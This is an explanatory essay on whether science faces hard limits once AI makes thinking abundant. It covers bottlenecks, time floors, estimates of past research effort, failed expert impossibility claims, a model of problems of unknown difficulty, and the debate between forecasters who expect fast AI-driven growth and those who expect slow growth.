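# Are there hard limits to how fast science can go, however much thinking is applied?

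## What is a scientific bottleneck, and when is it a hard limit?

A bottleneck in research is the step or input that currently limits the pace, so speeding up anything else helps little. For much of the history of science, the scarce input was skilled people. Fields with more good researchers generally discovered more, but each researcher took many years to train. AI systems now do some of the same work, and computing capacity grows far faster than universities can train graduates. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask what would limit science if thinking were no longer scarce. Some expect other bottlenecks to take over, such as slow experiments, expensive machines, or facts that nobody recorded. Others doubt that any particular bottleneck would last long against so much effort.

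Intellectual labour is work done by thinking (reading, theorising, designing, calculating, analysing), whether people or machines do it. It excludes handling samples, pouring concrete and waiting. The boundary is a little fuzzy, since much laboratory work consists of deciding what to do next, but a workable test is whether someone could do the job remotely, by computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use nearly the same test in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measuring the research effort of AI systems by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much.

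### Goals, routes and limits

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug does harm after ten years of daily use, and plans to give it to several thousand people and follow them for ten years. The bottleneck is the waiting, which hiring more statisticians would not shorten. Enrolling more patients would make the estimates for each year more precise, but it would not bring the tenth year forward, because that year is a serial step, one that cannot begin until an earlier step has finished. The trial therefore has a time floor, the shortest time in which anyone could get the result however much labour and equipment they had. That floor is ten years, plus the time needed for recruitment and analysis.

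Another example is testing whether a certain heavy particle exists. A collider smashes particles together, and because energy can turn into mass, the collision energy limits the mass of any new particle produced. Better analysis can find rarer events in the collisions already recorded, but it can't find a particle that the collider never had enough energy to make. Thinking and equipment are complementary inputs in this case, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

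A mathematician working on a conjecture (a statement that looks true but that nobody has proved) doesn't need to build apparatus or wait for results from patients. The bottleneck is intellectual labour, so adding much more of it should help most directly here. MacAskill and Moorhouse think abundant machine thinking would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

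A bottleneck may be a soft limit or a hard one. A soft limit holds with present tools, methods or institutions but could move if they changed. A hard limit is one that no amount of intellectual labour can pass, even by designing new tools. Allowing for new tools matters because nearly every experimental science would reach a limit almost at once if the number of thinkers grew but the equipment stayed fixed. A very large research workforce would also improve the equipment. Part of it would work on stronger magnets, cheaper tunnels or other ways of accelerating particles, so the energy of any existing collider is a soft limit. Whether there is some energy that no buildable machine could reach depends on physics, not on the equipment laboratories now have.

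The conjecture may turn out to be the hardest limit of the three, though it looks like the softest. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a mechanical procedure can list, leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. If the conjecture is one of them, no amount of work will produce a proof from those axioms. Usually nobody can tell this in advance, and a century of failed attempts looks much the same whether a proof is impossible or just hard to find.

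A limit can block one route to a goal without blocking the goal itself. The goal is the knowledge or capability that someone wants, a route is one way of getting it, and circumvention means reaching the goal by a route that avoids the bottleneck. The ten-year floor applies to the route of giving people this drug and watching what happens. The company wants knowledge about harm, and it might get some of that from the medical records of people who have taken a closely related drug for decades, or from a good enough model of how the compound damages tissue. These substitutes might well prove too weak, but the length of the trial does not establish that. The physicists have other routes as well. Particles from space hit the atmosphere with more energy than any collider supplies, and a heavy particle can slightly shift quantities that physicists measure at low energies. The mathematician might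 adopt a further axiom, or prove a weaker statement that serves the same purpose.

A claim that some limit is hard means little until its author has defined the goal, including how sure the answer has to be. Anyone can make a limit hard by including the method in the goal. For example, it is impossible to watch patients for ten years in less than ten years, but nobody needs to do that. Someone can also avoid a limit by weakening the goal until a quick method meets it. For example, they might offer a plausible guess about ten-year safety when a regulator asked for stronger evidence.

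### Whether at all, and how soon

People in this debate tend to confuse two questions, whether something can ever be discovered or built and how long that would take. In the drug case, nobody doubts that the answer can be found, and people disagree only about the time needed. With the conjecture, both questions are open, since there may be no proof, and if there is one, nobody knows how long it will take to find.

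A limit on what science can eventually achieve is different from a limit on how fast it can get there. Even if physics permits a machine, it may not exist within a decade. An experiment that needs ten years delays a result, but that doesn't mean there is anything science will fail to learn. Such a delay is tiny compared with the history of a discipline, though it may largely determine a forecast for the 2030s.

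In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) keep the questions apart, asking first how capable machines can become in principle and then how quickly. They hold that even a machine far more capable than large groups of human experts would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Such a machine might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, they add, but confirming them would still depend on physical delays such as the rates of chemical reactions. Yet when they discuss obstacles to AI progress, they contrast frictions with "fundamental limitations", and describe the latter as causing a plateau "for a number of years (or more)". A plateau of a few years concerns how soon machines improve, and by the definitions above it could easily come from a soft limit.

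Some limits are hard to classify as either bottlenecks or hard limits. The researcher Carl Shulman discusses one, local weather forecasting, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the prediction. Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might add "an extra week or so" to such forecasts. His figure is offhand, but it seems right that more effort always helps, but each small gain takes an enormous amount of it. His example sets no particular day beyond which forecasting must stop. Still, for someone who wants to know today whether it will storm on a given date next year, the limit is hard in practice. Whether the limit matters also depends on the goal, since a farmer who only wants dry hay can build a barn instead of relying on a forecast.

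### How much thinking is more than ever before?

The question about limits usually comes with a condition attached: suppose that research could draw on more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever applied. A rough calculation puts a size on that. MacAskill and Moorhouse work with roughly ten million researchers in the world today, a figure they take from Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2023), in *How many people in the world do research and development?* They put the growth of that number at 4% a year, rounding down an estimate of 4.3% for 1930 to 2015 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Suppose that the number has always grown at 4%. The total of all past research is then the sum of a shrinking series that runs back in time from the present:

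10 million ÷ 0.04 = 250 million researcher-years

That is only 25 years of work at present staffing. A workforce a thousand times larger, or ten billion researchers, would do the same 250 million researcher-years of work in about nine days.

The number of scientists is uncertain, but this hardly affects the result. Science|Business (2021) reported a UNESCO count of 8.8 million. *How many Researchers are there in the World* (Haak, Ayan and Ginther, 2021) gives 14 million full-time equivalents, or 97 million people if everyone who does research and development as a primary or secondary part of their job counts. Using 97 million raises the past total to about 2.4 billion researcher-years, but the thousandfold workforce grows in the same proportion and still needs nine days to match it. Only the growth rate changes the answer. The UNESCO count rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, or about 3.3%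 a year. At that rate the nine days become eleven, and at 1% a year they become about five weeks.

The number of researchers certainly did not grow at a constant rate in the distant past. Extrapolating 4% annual growth backwards gives less than one researcher in the world in 1600, when Galileo and Kepler were both working. The error is small, however, because under the same assumption all research before 1930 makes up little more than 2% of the total. If the true amount of early research was ten times larger, the nine days again become about eleven.

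The assumption of equal quality is a more serious problem. The sum counts Einstein's work in 1905 the same as any other researcher-year. It also measures only the effort that went into research, not what it produced. Ten billion people could not rediscover all of science in nine days, because much of the original work consisted of waiting for experiments, and because each generation built on what the previous one had found. The figure does show that if the supply of researchers, human or artificial, ever grew a thousandfold, they would surpass the total amount of scientific thinking done before them in their second week.

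MacAskill and Moorhouse project how AI research effort would grow in the decade after parity, the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. In 2025 they thought parity likely within two decades. Their conservative case assumes that a shortage of electric power has stopped training runs from getting larger and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing capacity for running the models doubles. Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold (10^7) over the decade. In their aggressive case, AI research feeds back into better AI, and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 10^14 over the decade. They later give "ten billion-fold" for the conservative case, but 10^7 is the better figure to use because it matches both the entries in their table and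 the number they put into their model of technological progress.

On the conservative path, the thousandfold workforce arrives a little over four years after parity. Ten years after parity, the machines would match 10^14 human researchers and would do as much research labour as in all of the past in about eighty seconds. Over those ten years they would supply about 60 trillion researcher-years, around 240,000 times the total before parity. A company that began a ten-year drug trial on the day of parity would be getting its results at about the end of that period.

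These are extrapolations, and the trends behind them could break. Genewein and colleagues multiply three recent annual trends in a similar way: hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times more efficient. The result is roughly tenfold growth a year in effective computing power, or ten billion-fold over a decade. They calculate that even if investment stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. Computing power is not the same as research, and larger models could use up much of the gain. But even if the conservative projection is too high by a factor of a thousand, the workforce at the end of the decade would still be ten thousand times the present human one.

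### What hangs on the answer

Economic forecasts give some idea of the stakes. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, estimated by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, more than 400 times as much, from a model by the research group Epoch AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-run estimate below 0.04 points, which would raise the ratio to more than 700.

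The comparison is rough, because Acemoglu estimated the productivity of the US economy and Epoch AI modelled the output of the whole world. Ege Erdil, the Epoch AI model's lead author, has also said that he does not personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. If that model is excluded, the highest entry is 18%, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the gap is still more than 250-fold. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists whether AI can automate innovation itself among the main reasons forecasters disagree. That depends heavily on which bottlenecks would remain once thinking is abundant.

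## Why doubt that any bottleneck would survive so much thought?

People who doubt that bottlenecks would last tend to argue informally, but their case comes down to three observations and two inferences:

1. Research could soon draw on far more intellectual labour than everyone in history has applied.
2. Much smaller efforts have got round bottlenecks that experts thought final.
3. For most goals, researchers have tried only a few of the possible routes.
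4. So the failure of everyone so far to get past a bottleneck is weak evidence that it is a hard limit.
5. So anyone who wants to be confident in a hard limit needs something stronger than a record of failure.

This argument is a reason to be unsure about each claimed limit, but not to expect that any particular one will be overcome.

### How much more labour

The first premise depends on forecasts about AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a conservative projection, which implies that within ten years of matching human researchers, AI would do about 240,000 times all past research labour. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman bases his estimate on the number of chips instead. Factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year. He thinks that if each chip ran software as good as the best human experts day and night, it might do the work of forty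 or more of today's employees. The workforce on AI and chip design would then grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

A workforce that size would waste a lot of effort, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as many researchers get only about thirty times as much done in a year. Applying the same discount crudely to the 240,000-fold total leaves about 11,000-fold. Copies of a single AI model might duplicate more than people do, since they would tend to overlook the same things. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that about half of the apparent duplication among humans is due to a fall in average ability as a profession expands, which wouldn't happen with copies. Ten thousand times past effort seems a reasonable round number for testing the rest of the argument.

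### What experts ruled out, and how others did it

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but never their chemical composition. Chemists then worked on samples, and nobody could fetch a sample of a star. The solution was to analyze starlight. Some twenty years before Comte wrote, the Bavarian lens-maker Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, without knowing what caused them. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen explained the lines in 1859. Each element absorbs light at the same wavelengths at which it glows when heated, so the dark lines show which elements the Sun's outer layers contain. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars the same way.

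The physiologist Johannes Müller wrote in the 1830s that probably nobody would ever measure the speed of a nerve signal. He assumed the signal was enormously fast, and a nerve is at most a metre or so long, whereas physicists had timed light across the distances between planets. Müller's own student Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed around 1850 in a frog's leg. He stimulated the nerve at two points, one farther from the muscle than the other, and timed how much later the muscle responded to the farther one. The signal travelled at roughly 30 metres a second, slower than a modern express train.

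The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, two months after the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine was out of reach with known materials and engines. Newcomb reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area only by four, so a craft large enough to carry people would be too heavy for its wings. His scaling rule is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, and the Wrights had a light petrol engine, wing shapes they had tested in a wind tunnel, and a way of controlling the craft in the air.

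Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester in 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists were then splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Almost every proton missed, so accelerating them took far more energy than the rare hits released. Within weeks, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of using neutrons instead. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and if each reaction released more than one neutron, the process could keep going without anyone accelerating more particles. He did not know of an element that behaved this way. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

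None of these four had found a law that forbade the goal. Comte, Newcomb and Rutherford ruled out the methods they could think of, and Müller guessed wrong about a quantity. The efforts that proved them wrong were small by modern standards, except for the work on the reactor. These cases support the second premise fairly well, since it requires only that such cases exist.

More recent cases concern cost and speed, not claims that a goal was impossible. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, uses the Human Genome Project as an example. Its planners expected the project to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment.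 They did notice a bottleneck and work on it, but they saved only two years out of fifteen, and about 8% of the sequence remained unread until 2022.

A more dramatic case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, more than half of the 250 million for all past research on the estimate from constant growth. The figure isn't a realistic forecast, since it implies nearly two million people working out protein structures for 80 years. A predicted structure is also worth less than a measured one, and AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured. But an estimate based on how long laboratory methods take would still have vastly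 overstated the difficulty of getting usable structures.

### Breakthroughs that never came

Confident promises that failed are just as easy to find. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion plant sells electricity. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but no vaccine has yet been licensed.

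These failures are evidence about how long goals take to reach, but much weaker evidence about whether they are possible, because people can miss deadlines for decades even when a limit is soft. In 2025, four decades after Heckler spoke, US regulators approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents nearly all HIV infections when people inject it twice a year. It isn't a vaccine, but it does much of what a vaccine would do for someone who wants to avoid infection.

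Selection bias affects both lists. People remember what Comte and Rutherford said because it turned out to be wrong. Nobody publishes anthologies of experts who correctly said that something couldn't work, though there were certainly many. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, which were squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. It was right about all four, although the proofs that the geometry problems can't be solved with ruler and compass came only in 1837 and 1882. To find out how often experts are wrong about limits, one would need to list their claims before the outcomes were known, and later count how many were wrong.

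### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics comes closest to supplying such a list, since we usually know when a conjecture was stated and whether it has been settled. The time needed to settle one varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has a table that includes the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years (1963 to 1971), and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78 (1890 to 1968).

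Estimates based only on solved problems make the wait for a solution look too short. In 2010 *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answers it can quickly check.) Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 open. The simplest curve that fitted was an exponential in which conjectures are settled at a rate of 1% a year, for an average wait of 100 years. Other curves fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette warned that the growing number of mathematicians hides the true pattern.

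They also gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, which seems too high even on their own model. A steady 1% chance a year gives 41% if counted from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 it had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only about 11%. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, did a similar exercise for the research group AI Impacts with data from 2014 and 2020. She used a standard method from medical statistics that counts each open conjecture as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. Half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after someone posed them, which corresponds to about a 0.6% chance of resolution each year. She lists several biases, including that people may be more likely to remember an old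 conjecture if someone solved it, and that very hard problems become famous because they are hard. The last hundred years of her survival curve rest on few cases.

On an exponential curve, an old conjecture has the same chance of being solved next year as a new one. If that is right, two centuries of failure are almost no evidence of whether a solution is near, at least among problems famous enough to get on the list. The curves also describe a period when the supply of mathematicians changed slowly. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on a single day in August that an unreleased model had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A half-life in years is not very useful for forecasting when the amount of work done in a year can jump like that.

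### Are there really so many untried routes?

In many fields the number of things to try is enormous. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10^60 possible drug-sized molecules, and they have catalogued hundreds of millions of substances. But almost all of the untried molecules would be useless as drugs, so we can't tell from the count alone how many good options remain.

It matters more whether the routes share a step. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses AI research, where the suspected bottleneck is computing power for experiments. In a common economic model, research stalls if any essential input does. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that progress may instead depend on the most successful route. Researchers might learn from small experiments, design better ones, or improve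 the software that surrounds a model, and only one of these has to work. The objection about computing power holds only if a shortage would block all of them.

That is a good point when the routes are separate. But three ways of developing a drug may use different chemistry and still all end in a trial on patients. Premise three would then be true but wouldn't help the argument. Someone who appeals to untried routes should be able to describe at least one that avoids the bottleneck, or explain why the known routes are a poor guide to the rest. For Comte's problem, they could have pointed to Fraunhofer's lines, which were already in print.

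### How much does failure tell us?

The fourth premise is an inference about probability that can be checked with a simple model. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His examples include economical fusion reactors and the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He supposes that each problem takes a total effort of D to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing.

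Someone very unsure of D should spread their belief fairly evenly over orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They would think D about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Let x be the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y the most that could be necessary. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

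Every doubling of the total adds the same amount to this chance. If effort z has already failed, D must be above z, and the probabilities of the remaining values rise in proportion. The chance that multiplying the total by k will succeed is then log(k) ÷ log(y/z).

Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible, so the model needs room for a hard limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one. Otherwise, the difficulty lies somewhere in the 12 orders of magnitude beyond past effort, with equal chances for each. Multiplying total effort by 10,000 covers four of the twelve, so it succeeds with probability

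0.8 × 4/12 = 27%

If an effort ten thousand times greater than all previous efforts combined fails, the remaining possibilities are a hard limit, which started at 20%, and success somewhere in the eight orders of magnitude not yet covered, which started at 53%. The chance of a hard limit then becomes 0.20/0.73, or about 27%, only seven percentage points higher than before.

Earlier failures would have mattered even less. Suppose researchers had already spent 10,000 researcher-years on the problem, and that at the outset one researcher-year might have been enough. The original range covered 16 orders of magnitude, of which past work ruled out four. Working backwards, the chance of a hard limit must have been about 16% before anyone started, and those failures raised it to 20%. On these assumptions, the fourth premise is correct.

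The assumptions do most of the work, however, especially the width of the range:

| Orders of magnitude beyond past effort | Chance that 10,000 times the effort succeeds | Chance of a hard limit if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 53% | 43% |
| 12 | 27% | 27% |
| 24 | 13% | 23% |

If the possible difficulty of the problem spans only four orders of magnitude, the new effort covers every case in which the problem is soluble, so failure would show that it is insoluble. If the range is 24 orders of magnitude, failure is very weak evidence of that, but success is also unlikely. It is inconsistent to assume the wide range when dismissing past failures and the narrow one when predicting success. Not knowing how difficult a problem is gives us reason to doubt that there is a hard limit, but equally to doubt that the extra labour will be enough.

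A wide range also makes the difference between hard and soft limits matter less in practice. Twelve orders of magnitude beyond 10,000 researcher-years is 10^16 researcher-years, but on the conservative projection, all the machines in the world would do about 6 × 10^13 in the decade after parity. A problem near the top of the range could be solved in principle, but not within that decade, even if all research effort went into it.

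People often know more than that an attempt failed. Cotton-Barratt gives two cases in which the even spread is wrong. In the first, a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable part, so the whole task must take at least as long as the predictable part. A ten-year drug trial would be such a part if nothing could replace it. In the second, a slow method is sure to work, which limits how difficult the task can be. People can also learn why attempts failed. If twenty designs fail for unrelated reasons, the next one may work, but if they all fail for the same reason, that suggests the problem is general.

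Readers also questioned the starting assumptions. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, in which a 1% increase in total effort brings the same small chance of success however much effort came before. One commenter on the copy at the forum LessWrong, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, asked why difficulty should follow this distribution, and whether it did for any set of solved problems.

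We can get a rough answer from the conjectures. If total effort on a problem grows by a steady percentage each year, a Pareto distribution implies a constant yearly chance of solution. Bergal found this pattern, as did Hisano and Sornette, and their estimates of the yearly chance range from 0.6% to 1%. If effort grew by 2% a year (about the rate of population growth) to 4% a year (the rate for researchers), each 1% increase in total effort brought a 0.15% to 0.5% chance of success. Multiplying total effort by ten thousand would then solve between 75% and 99% of the open conjectures.

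That is far more hopeful than 27%, and it deserves some weight because it comes from a record of actual problems. But nobody has measured the effort that went into each conjecture, and a Pareto distribution leaves out hard limits. Problems in a laboratory science may also behave quite differently. The reasonable range for a poorly understood bottleneck seems very wide, perhaps from 10% to 90%.

### Would the argument also defend perpetual motion?

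An inventor of perpetual motion machines could use all five steps to argue that the long run of failures proves little, because much more labour is coming, experts have been wrong before, and most designs remain untried. If the argument supports perpetual motion, something must be wrong with it.

But the case against the perpetual-motion inventor has never rested on past failures alone. Energy is conserved in every process physicists have measured, and the law also covers designs nobody has drawn yet, so it doesn't matter how many remain untried. His machine can work only if the law is false, and a better arrangement of weights and wheels won't make it false. The law is the kind of stronger ground that the fifth premise requires. Even an impossibility proof can have a loophole in its assumptions, but that leaves much less room for hope than the general possibility that someone may think of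 something.

The Academy's decision of 1775 is a harder case for the fifth premise. Its members had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible, and physicists did not formulate the general law of energy conservation until the 1840s. The members relied largely on long experience of bad submissions and on what they knew of mechanics, and they were right. A trained sense of why attempts fail may be worth more than the simple model allows. But the Academy only had to decide whether reading more submissions was a good use of time, and one can sensibly stop working on a problem while thinking it quite possible that a solution exists.

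The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a proven limit as a sign that progress will be fast. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, concludes that there are no nontrivial lower bounds, or proven minimums, on how long machines might take to reach superhuman ability, and that scenarios lasting days or weeks remain plausible. But the lack of a lower bound doesn't rule out several decades either.

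### Is labour the right input?

Perhaps discoveries depend less on the amount of thinking than on other things, such as instruments, experiments or the time ideas take to mature. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that artificial general intelligence has clearly arrived, whatever people call it, yet everyday life has hardly changed. He may be judging too early, since people have had very little time to use such systems. But his observation is awkward for anyone who expected abundant thought to transform everything at once.

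The claim in the title of Kang and colleagues' study is similarly awkward. If knowledge grows linearly, by about the same amount each year, while the number of researchers grows exponentially, the extra researchers don't seem to speed it up. One explanation is that knowledge depends only on the passage of time, in which case ten billion researchers would do no better than ten million. Another is that it depends on the logarithm of total effort, so that each doubling of the total adds the same amount. Steady exponential growth in effort would then also produce linear growth in knowledge. In a second essay, about whole fields rather than single problems, Cotton-Barratt expects a roughly logarithmic relationship for research in general.

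Past data can't easily separate these explanations, because effort and time have increased together. A sudden jump in effort would separate them, and mathematics has now had one. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". So progress in mathematics wasn't limited by time alone. But mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, so we can infer little about biology from this.

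Progress could accelerate greatly even if its pace rose only with the logarithm of research effort. At the suggestion of the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse work out a case in which this happens because the tasks that people can do in parallel run out. Ten million times the effort then raises productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to 19.6%, a thirteenfold increase. This is a tiny return on so much effort, and the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average, so a standstill in particle physics needn't prevent a century's worth of progress elsewhere. That is a fair answer for the whole economy, but it doesn't help a physicist who wants to find a particular particle.

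### Who has to prove what?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before any evidence comes in. Its defenders must therefore give strong evidence for it, and showing that such growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out is not enough.

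He makes the point with examples of how demanding the growth assumptions are. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while machine intelligence does so within 18 months in one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rapid growth also tends to stop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but near the end of that year the population is a little over eight billion.

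Thorstad's principle is sound, but it places a burden of proof on both sides. The argument about bottlenecks concludes only that people should be unsure, and someone can accept that while giving an intelligence explosion a very low probability. Someone who is certain that drug development will always take ten years is also making a strong claim that needs support. Thorstad's objection does apply to anyone who goes from "nobody has shown that this limit is hard" to "this limit will soon fall". The model of unknown difficulty supports him on this point, since a 27% chance of success doesn't justify predicting success.

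He adds that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

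Shulman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chip data. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he notes that the labour needed to keep chips improving grew about eighteenfold, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew a millionfold. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled between four and five times for each doubling of labour. If computers did the research, each improvement in chips would supply many more researchers than the next one required.

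Both read the figures correctly. Whether growing difficulty stops progress depends on whether a field's output adds to its own supply of labour. Chips could do that once the AI systems that run on them can design new ones. A new blood-pressure drug doesn't help find the next one, so the extra labour in medicine has to come from outside the field. Thorstad's forty-fold decline is therefore a better warning of how much extra labour medicine could absorb.

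### One limit and many

Someone can doubt that any particular limit will hold and still be confident that at least one will. Suppose a goal requires overcoming ten bottlenecks, and each has an 80% chance of being overcome, independently of the others. The chance of overcoming all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

With five separate routes of this kind, the chance that at least one is completely clear is 43%, and with twenty it is 90%. But if all the routes share a bottleneck, the chance can't exceed 80%, however many routes there are. The 11% for a single route may also be too low, because its bottlenecks may not be independent. For example, a better theory of how cells work might remove several obstacles to a drug at once.

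These numbers are invented, but it is useful to ask how many things must go right in any real forecast and how many alternatives exist. Optimists often describe the alternatives and sceptics the obstacles, and both can seem convincing for a while.

### How each camp explains away the other

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has spent the last couple of years seeking out conversations with people on both sides. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, says their forecasts range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of economic growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more, even though they have heard each other's reasons.

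Cotra thinks each camp relies on a simple reading of history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in that time without a visible jump in the growth rate. Those who expect fast change look back about 10,000 years. Growth may have been 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so 2% is already a great acceleration, and they see no reason for it to be a ceiling. In their account, more people had more ideas, which improved food production and so supported more people. AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves would restart that loop.

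Each camp also has what Cotra calls an error theory, an explanation of why the other side keeps going wrong. The slow camp says that people have always expected the next invention to change everything, and that a plausible story about rapid change always omits some source of delay, so finding no flaw in the story is no reason to believe it. The fast camp says that sceptics assume there must be bottlenecks and then look for some. It argues that any particular bottleneck, when examined, might bring growth down from an imagined peak of 1,000% but gives no reason for growth to stay at 2%, or even at 10%. Cotra says that she leans towards the fast camp and may not be giving a perfectly balanced account.

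Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* is a good example of the fast camp's method. It goes through the ways a shortage of data might hold AI back and answers each one, while conceding in its subtitle that they will slow things down. Someone in the slow camp could find every answer convincing and still not change their mind, because they are worried about a delay that the paper doesn't list.

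Both error theories rely on selected history, as the anthologies of bad predictions do. One side remembers predicted revolutions that never happened, while the other remembers obstacles that were overcome. Neither theory is foolish, and both could be true, since an obstacle can be overcome decades after enthusiasts said it would be. But people who hold an error theory can discount an argument without finding a flaw in it, which probably explains why so much discussion has produced so little agreement.

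Shulman, in his own interview with 80,000 Hours, at least names the kind of obstacle that would change his mind. He thinks the most promising candidate is a production process that needs a fixed amount of calendar time, as pregnancy does. He looked for one that would prevent fast growth, considering crystals that have to grow, metal that has to cool and experiments that take years, but found no good example and invited other people to suggest some. A sceptic would reply that the people who planned fusion power also failed to foresee what would delay it.

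## How can more thinking replace or speed up experiments?

Most of the slow steps that sceptics point to are experiments. Thinking can change which experiments people need and how they run them, though it can't make a chemical reaction run faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list half a dozen ways to do this. All of them have some precedent, but some save much more time than others.

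### Old data

Scientists can avoid some new experiments by learning more from the data they already have. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated from existing observations where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest looked there from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the spot, as Ni (2016) recounts in *Genesis of general relativity*.

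Le Verrier also found, in 1859, that Mercury's whole orbit was turning slightly too fast, by 38 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He used 397 observations made in Paris between 1801 and 1842, and 14 of Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun. Astronomers again looked for an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and nobody had a convincing replacement until Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915.

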